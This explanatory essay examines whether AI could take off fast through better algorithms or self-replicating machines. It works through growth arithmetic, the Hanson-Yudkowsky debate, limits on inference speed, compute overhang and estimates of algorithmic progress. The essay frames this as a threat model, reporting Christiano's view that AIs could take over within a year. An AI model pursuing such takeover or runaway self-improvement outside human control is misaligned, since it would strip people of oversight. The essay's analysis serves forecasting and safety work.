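# Fast AI takeoff through better algorithms or self-replicating machines, and the physical limits on each

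## Two routes to a fast takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years rather than decades. Better algorithms could cause one by making AI suddenly quicker, more numerous or more capable on existing chips. Self-replicating machines, perhaps engineered organisms, could also cause one by gathering energy and materials quickly enough to give AI great physical power in the same short span.

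Some of the people who build these systems now treat the first possibility as a real prospect. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Naam (2026) made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the day before the Hinton and Bengio warning.

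Writers define a fast takeoff differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days and "moderate" for one of months or years, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*. Much of what people now call a fast takeoff is moderate on his scale.

### What grows, and how quickly

Thinking ability and physical power can grow separately, and different things limit how fast each grows. An AI that learned overnight to do a mathematician's year of work in an afternoon would control no more steel or electricity than it did the day before. A chain of automated factories that doubled in size every year would gain physical power even if its software never improved. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly treats an intelligence explosion, a technological explosion and an industrial explosion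 separately.

AI systems run on compute, or computing power, which is measured by the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it does well at some task such as predicting text. Training uses a great many chips for weeks or months. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or do a task, and each running copy needs only a small part of those chips. Once a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies, so a more capable model can also bring a much larger AI workforce. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

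The simplest kind of fast growth is exponential, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time stays constant. At a continuous growth rate *g*, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by *g*, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

When growth accelerates, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 24 months. A thousandfold gain, which takes ten doublings, therefore comes within two years. On paper the quantity becomes infinite at month 24, but in reality some limit intervenes first. Accelerating growth can still be slow. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, ten of them take about 78 months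 instead of 120. A takeoff can also be fast without accelerating, since a steady doubling time of one month gives a thousandfold gain in ten months.

AI progress is one example of a doubling time that has shortened. The evaluator METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days from 2023 on. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same data, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, or doubling times of roughly 230 and 110 days. This is evidence of a speed-up but not yet of an explosion, because a single step from one steady exponential to a faster one would produce much the same numbers.

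### What each route consumes

The algorithmic route needs compute, but it could be sudden because the chips are already in place. If researchers find a way to do the same work with a tenth of the operations, a data centre can run ten times as many copies of the model as soon as it installs the new software, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. Its operator could also use the gain to build a more capable successor. If AI does the research, it can use each gain to search for the next one. Whether that loop speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

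The replicating route relies on systems that make working copies of themselves from outside materials and energy. Such a system can be a machine, an organism or a whole industry, and the raw material it turns into copies is called its feedstock. Because the copies also make copies, the total stock keeps doubling for as long as the inputs last. One kilogram of such machinery would grow to a billion tonnes in 40 doublings, which would take 40 years if the doubling time were a year, a little over three years if it were a month, and less than six weeks if it were a day. The speed of this route therefore depends mainly on the doubling time, which differs enormously between automated factories, living cells and hypothetical molecular machines.

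Each route can speed up the other. Clever AI could design better replicators, and robots could build more chips for AI to run on. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the second process as a feedback loop in which robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories.

### Where the ideas come from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the algorithmic route its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He also guessed that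 it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks prescient now.

The argument gives a reason to expect each generation of machines to produce a better one, but no reason to expect the intervals between generations to shrink or the improvements to stay large.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that gap in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.) Yudkowsky expected the gain to be local and sudden. He pictured a small team using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. Science had improved people's ideas for centuries without changing the brain that produced them, but this AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Little would happen until it passed some threshold, after which each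 improvement would lead to more than one further improvement, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when each neutron sets free more than one other. He thought hardware would help too, since processors ran at two billion cycles a second while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody yet knew how to use that speed for thinking.

Hanson expected growth across a whole economy. He counted three great jumps in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each multiplied the growth rate a hundredfold or more, but in farming and industry no small group took most of the gains, because others copied the innovations and the innovators needed trade partners. He used Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968.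 By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since he still had to buy chips and electricity from outside and couldn't improve either.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones, and how much a project depends on its suppliers. The evidence since then is mixed. The leading models are general-purpose, as Yudkowsky expected, rather than the many narrow specialists he took Hanson to be predicting. But building them took thousands of researchers and very large purchases of chips and power, far more than a small team in a basement would have.

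Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be claiming about sixty doublings of capability in a week, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this was wrong except perhaps for the very end. He expected some years to reach the critical point, then a gain of a hundredfold to a millionfold up to molecular nanotechnology, and further growth after that. In this account, better algorithms come first and make self-replicating machines possible. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson had extrapolated from past jumps in growth to a future economy that doubles in about a month. Such an economy would grow about four-thousandfold in a year, which is a fast takeoff by any ordinary standard, though one without a single winner.

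Bostrom later put the question of speed into a formula:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence; *O* is "optimization power", the effort put into improving it; and *R* is "recalcitrance", its resistance to being improved. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that the pattern of growth depends heavily on *R*. If AI did most of the work on AI, effort would grow roughly in proportion to intelligence. Growth would then be exponential if resistance stayed constant. If resistance also rose in proportion to intelligence, the two increases would cancel, so the system would gain the same amount each year and each doubling would take about twice as long as the last. If resistance fell as intelligence rose, doubling times would shrink, producing an explosion in the strict sense.

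Bostrom thought that an AI's resistance to improvement would hold steady or drop around the human level. For instance, a new AI could absorb what people have written by reading the whole internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers would probably have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. This seems right, and they largely have. Today's models learned from a large share of the public web, on enormous numbers of chips, while they were still well short of human ability at most things. This removes one source of a sudden jump but leaves others, including better algorithms.

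No doubling time follows from the formula alone because, as Benthall points out, Bostrom gave no units for any of its three terms. Benthall also argues that self-improvement must stall, because no system can exceed perfect accuracy or calculate faster than its hardware permits, and because new data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but the argument doesn't show how high they are. Yudkowsky had already granted that finite hardware sets limits, while maintaining that they lie far above the human brain.

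### The slowest necessary step

The slowest step in a process limits its speed, and once that step is sped up, the next slowest becomes the limit. Forethought estimates that training a leading AI model takes three months. Suppose the research before that takes six. If AI did the research a hundred times faster, it would take about two days, but the whole cycle would only shrink from nine months to a little over three, almost all of it training. Speeding up the research a million times would save only about two more days. To go faster, developers would need shorter training runs, and then something else would limit them, perhaps the experiments they use to decide what to train.

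The same reasoning applies to partial automation. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If those tasks now took no time at all and people needed as long as before for the other 74%, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The large speed-ups come when the share left to people gets close to zero, which is one reason a smooth rise in automation could produce an abrupt rise in speed.

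Physical steps are slower still. Forethought estimates that getting new chip designs into production takes many months and building new chip factories takes years. Self-replicating machines could face similar delays if they can't make all of their own parts. Yudkowsky imagined machines that make 25%, 90% or even 99% of themselves but still need one last expensive computer chip from outside. Such machines can double only as fast as their supply of chips. If they could also make the chips, they would instead be limited by energy, feedstock, or the engineering of whatever their owners want them to build. Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that nanotechnology might develop gradually was this last limit, design and debugging. It is also the limit that much faster AI would do most to remove.

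## What a better algorithm gains on the same chips

A better algorithm can cut the computation needed to train a model, run it, or both. Running a model with less computation helps immediately, but a cut in training computation helps only when the next training run ends.

Published estimates mostly measure savings in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as the physical compute spent on training multiplied by the efficiency gain. The efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the compute needed for a given result. Suppose a developer's chips can perform 10^26 operations in a three-month run, and a new method reaches any given level of ability with a tenth of the operations. With the same 10^26 operations, the next run produces a model about as good as the old method would have produced with 10^27. Without the new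 method, the developer would have needed ten times as many chips or a run of two and a half years.

An algorithm can save much more compute in training a model than in running it. DistilBERT, an early small language model, learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training compute. But it still had 60% as many weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so running it took perhaps half as much compute. This technique, called distillation, also requires a capable model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't produce new ones.

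### More copies, better copies or faster copies

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, for a total of 5 million tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes everything, including its reasoning, in tokens.) If someone finds a way to run an equally good model with a tenth of the computation per token, the same chips can write 50 million tokens a second.

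The operator could run a million copies at the old speed, or keep 100,000 copies and switch to a model that needs ten times as much computation per token. The larger model should be better at hard problems, but someone has to train it first. There is no good rule for converting such gains into a single quantity of AI labour. A rough guess in *Appendix*, a note on that relationship, is that labour multiplies by the efficiency gain raised to the power 1.1, so a tenfold gain would be worth about 12.6 times the labour.

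What the operator usually can't do is keep 100,000 copies and have each write 500 tokens a second.

### Why each copy speeds up less

A model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next, and for every token the hardware must bring the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how long this takes. On a single chip,

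time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

where *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes each one takes up, *B* the bytes the chip can read from memory per second, *b* the number of requests it handles together, and *C* the operations it can perform per second.

Llama 3 70B is an open model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, and Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second. The model is too big for one H100's memory, but if it fit, reading the weights for each token would take 42 milliseconds, which caps the speed at 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one request would take only about 0.14 milliseconds per token, so the chip could handle about 300 requests in the same 42 milliseconds by using each weight for all of them as it arrives. Extra copies therefore take little extra time to run. An algorithm that cut only the arithmetic tenfold would allow up to 3,000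 requests at once but would not speed up any of them.

Each extra copy takes more hardware time on long tasks, because it also has to read its own stored record of the text so far and can't share that reading with the other copies. Mistral Large 2's weights take up 244 gigabytes, and each copy's record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes. With more than about seven copies on the same hardware, reading these records takes longer than reading the weights.

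The obvious way to speed up one copy is to split the model across many chips, so that each reads only a share of the weights. But the chips then have to combine their partial results, about four times in each of the model's layers, and the delay grows as more chips take part. In Erdil's simpler model, with enough requests to keep the chips busy but no more,

time per token = pN/(nB) + 8Lt(√n − 1)

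where *n* is the number of chips, *L* the number of layers and *t* the delay for one hop between chips, about a millionth of a second. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Passing signals (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |

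Adding chips beyond 26 makes each copy slower, even if the operator can afford them. Bigger models hit this limit at lower speeds. In the same analysis, GPT-3 reaches at most 148 tokens a second, and the reported design of GPT-4 reaches at most 56.

Erdil's rule of thumb is that top speed falls with the square root of model size. If the tenfold saving comes from a model with a tenth of the weights and the usual proportions, each copy can run about 3.2 times as fast. The data centre would go from 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second to about 316,000 copies at 158. If the number of layers stays the same and only the bytes per layer fall tenfold, the top speed of a large model only slightly more than doubles. Even doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the delay per token by at most 20% when texts are short.

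Some algorithms reduce the delay directly. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Erdil calculates that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at nearly the same cost. A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of computer-use tasks in which the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and got more of them right.

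### Speeds in late 2026

Specialised chips have raised the limit. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed, on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. Cerebras (2026) makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory beside the processing cores, so only intermediate results have to travel between wafers. One wafer can read 21 quadrillion bytes a second, more than 6,000 times as many as an H100. Even allowing for the wafer's size, a fourteenfold gain in speed is modest compared with the increase in bandwidth, which fits Erdil's view that delays matter more than bandwidth.

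Other models are about as fast. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, runs at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times the best speed on ordinary AI chips. Mercury 2 was the fastest model in a July snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, at 939 tokens a second. It gets its speed largely from a different algorithm, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

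The closest example of a pure software gain came in October. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI got Astra to write up to eight times as fast as in its standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that OpenAI used its own models to improve the code. This is a large gain in serial speed (how fast one copy thinks) without exotic hardware. But operators normally set a standard mode to serve many users cheaply, so some of the speedup may come from giving each user a bigger share of the machine, and Harris doesn't separate that from the effect of better code.

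Customers pay a lot for speed. SemiAnalysis reports in *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* that the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and that 80% of its own AI spending in April went on that mode. Erdil found that providers' speeds and prices were consistent with a token's value rising with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives. Part of the value of speed must come from human impatience, which wouldn't matter to AIs working alone, but part comes from each step of a long task having to wait for the one before.

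At 750 tokens a second, a model already produces words about 200 times as fast as a person talks, though output speed is not a measure of thinking speed. That speedup is still far below what Yudkowsky's comparison between processors and neurons might suggest. Each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, enough for a processor to run more than a million cycles.

Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. Cerebras found that the ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, then about 12% of the original time was spent on other things, such as running tools. Even an infinitely fast model would then have finished those tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

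### The overhang argument

If plenty of chips already exist when someone finds a key method, the number of capable AIs could jump almost at once. This surplus of chips is usually called a compute overhang, or hardware overhang. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* defines it as having the hardware to run many powerful AI systems before the software exists. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training creates an overhang when building an AI takes much more computing power than running it.

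A toy calculation in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* divides the computing speed of the training chips by the computation for one forward pass, which normally yields one token, and gets 40 million passes a second. That would be enough to run 800,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* puts the number of copies in the millions. Both figures are probably too high for practical use, because chips do much less useful arithmetic when they write text than when they process many tokens in parallel, as in training. Erdil puts the difference at three to five times between writing text and reading a prompt, which uses chips in a similar way to training. That would reduce the 800,000 copies to between 160,000 and 270,000, which is still a very large workforce.

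Freeing the training chips does not by itself cause a jump in ability. An earlier and slightly worse model could have used the same chips, so if models improve in small steps, the AI workforce does too. Defenders of the argument reply that an AI built before the key insight gets no benefit from it, however much hardware is available. That is right, but the argument then depends on the insight being both large and sudden.

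The method also has to work at the scale of the existing chips. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some methods also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but became very valuable with models the size of GPT-4. Someone who found such a method too early would have to wait for more hardware. Today they might already have enough, but they would still need to test the method and train a model before running any copies.

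A developer would also have to free up the chips. Harris says that developers can move Nvidia's chips between training, running models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This seems technically right, though it is also a sales pitch. The harder problem is that the chips are already in use. OpenAI gave its Cerebras mode to only a few customers at first and promised wider access as capacity grew, which suggests it had no spare machines. A developer that wanted a million AI researchers tomorrow would have to take chips from paying customers or from its next training run. It might well do so if the new model were good enough.

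### Dividing one problem among many copies

A million copies are worth a million times one copy only if there are a million separate useful things to do. There may be that many in answering customers' questions, but research is different. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would.

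His example is a factory that makes robots. Its productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team, because someone has to find possible improvements, try them and build on the results. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but can't make any single run arbitrarily short.

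The copies also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* proposes that the copies specialise, since a model trained only on genetic data predicts such data better than an equally large model also trained on computer code. But specialised models no longer share the same weights, so an improvement to one doesn't automatically carry over to the rest.

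In other ways, AI copies should be much easier to organise than people. They can all start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use when AI takes over from humans, but he still expects a limit. Raising that limit further requires better tools for dividing up work, such as Anthropic's agent teams, and developing those tools also takes research.

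All this makes serial speed more useful than the same amount of labour in parallel. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can do the jobs of ten ordinary researchers one after another and use the result of each job to choose the next, which ten researchers working at once can't do.

Suppose research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies. If the data centre used its tenfold saving to run a million copies at the old speed, research would go 3.2 times as fast. If it instead ran 316,000 copies, each 3.2 times as fast, research would go between five and six times as fast, provided it didn't have to wait for physical experiments. The square root is only a guess. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied the real relationship. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point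 at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

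## How large and how sudden algorithmic gains have been

Epoch AI's best guess, in a February 2026 review, is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. A thousandfold gain would take three years at the central rate, ten years at the bottom of the range and about 21 months at the top. This range is too wide to show whether ordinary software progress is already close to the pace of a fast takeoff.

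### How researchers estimate the gains

Published estimates of yearly progress are based on existing models. For each model, researchers need the training compute, the release date and a score for ability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the usable records are short.

One method tracks how the compute models use to reach a given score changes over time. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI infers a gain of two to five times a year. With so few models, though, the method can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies that software improved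 fivefold in a month, or 244 million times a year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI.

The alternative is to fit an equation that relates compute, date and ability across many models. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and estimated gains of threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. They assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, partly because the labs with the most compute may also have the best methods. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold a year with their main approach and twentyfold with an alternative fit.

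Estimates of algorithmic gains usually include only the final model's training compute. For a distilled model, that leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so the gain looks bigger than it was. Developers can also inflate scores by training their models for popular tests. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and reason.

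Epoch AI still thinks "several times a year" is about right, because different methods all show rapid progress. But these methods share many of the same data problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is also unclear what could have produced such large gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the visible differences between them don't seem large enough to explain a millionfold gain.

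### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old designs alongside new ones to look for the source of that gain.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 1.5. They also tested the switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying all the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9, so small improvements evidently overlap.

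The team took figures from other researchers for three changes that were too hard to test: better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Including these brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Those measurements came from very small training runs, and the missing gains might appear only in larger ones. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each design's results:

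L − E = aC^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The constant *a* sets the height of the curve, and *α* sets how steeply loss falls as compute grows. The efficiency gain from switching designs is proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), where *C* is the compute that the old design uses. The gain is the same at every scale if both designs have the same *α*, and it grows with training compute if the new design has a larger *α*.

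The Transformer had the larger *α*. In the first version of the results, which Epoch AI quotes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The revised paper gives 7.9 and 29. In both versions, its advantage grew by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold rise in compute. Removing several components that researchers had added to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed the slope, so those improvements seem to help by about the same factor at any scale.

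Developers also learned to divide compute better between the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The two methods perform about equally well in small training runs, but the 2022 method does better in large ones.

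Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, about the size of a leading training run in 2023 on the trend they used. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a gain of 352 times, the Chinchilla recipe another 3.7 times, and everything else about 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The gain averages about 2.1 times a year over the whole period, well below Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress.

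All this relies on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure assumes that the curves keep their shape over a further increase of more than 100,000 times. An earlier version extended them to 10^23 operations and got a total above 20,000. The slopes could also be wrong, since few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs and better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers similarly thought for a long time that SGD, an old training method, was unsuitable for Transformers, until careful tuning made it almost as good as its rival. Another group's estimate gives some support at moderate scale, putting the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 operations, a hundred times the size of the largest LSTM runs in the study.

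If the pattern holds, the yearly rate of progress depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new algorithmic improvements. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. For a takeoff on existing chips, the useful comparison is with today's best method at today's scale. A growing lead over a design from 2012 is little evidence of improvement on that method, and the lead may stop growing if training runs stop getting larger.

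Scale-dependence also fails to explain some recent progress. Epoch AI notes that AI abilities improved in the year before its review even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the contribution of data directly. They gathered publicly known training recipes, from GPT-2's to the open model OLMo 2's, and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different texts.

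Over six years, better data made training with 10^19 operations 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is nearly a doubling each year.

Much of the data improvement came from choosing text more carefully. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb, a collection from 2025, holds text selected from scrapes of the whole web by a program trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

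Larger models may gain less from filtering, because low-quality text does more harm to small models, which have less capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must train on the same pages dozens of times, which makes it worse. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the team that ran it claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. The 12.0 figure is therefore probably too high for frontier models, at least for this kind of filtering. It doesn't cover synthetic text, which models generate to train other models and which the leading labs use widely.

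Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on the models themselves. Much of it has let developers train on more chips for longer without the run breaking down. This work may save no operations, but the large runs would not have been possible without it.

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that look much more like a sudden jump. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and released OpenAI's record as a first step. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures show how well the resulting base models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of their training.

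Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the number, which is also called log-perplexity. For each token in the sample, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and takes its negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens is the loss. Running the calculation backwards turns a loss into a typical probability, which is easier to picture. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

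| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

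The exact ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR's estimates range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The measurements may have problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would have been harder to predict, and without a correction GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were. That might make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years after the change.

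Even if the fall is real, part of it may come from more compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI's chart leaves out. In Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers, each tenfold rise in compute removed about 19% of the loss that training could remove. If OpenAI's models followed the same curve and training could in principle remove all of their loss, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven times the effective compute. If 0.5 of the loss were impossible to remove, it would take more than a hundred times as much. These rough estimates don't separate the effect of better algorithms and data from that of additional chips.

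### A breakthrough or a backlog

A commenter called gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw suggests that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then scaled up several times in quick succession, using compute that had been available before it had a method that worked. The dates roughly fit. Spud arrived close to the bend in METR's graph, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for another large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

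The size of the gains also fits gw's account. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, which is about twice the old rate rather than seven times. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If OpenAI has instead become much better at finding improvements, the steep decline should continue. A few more models may show which explanation is right.

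On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 there too, but a less distinct one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their levels aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the bend in OpenAI's curve was catching up after a delay. A delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so some of the acceleration is probably real.

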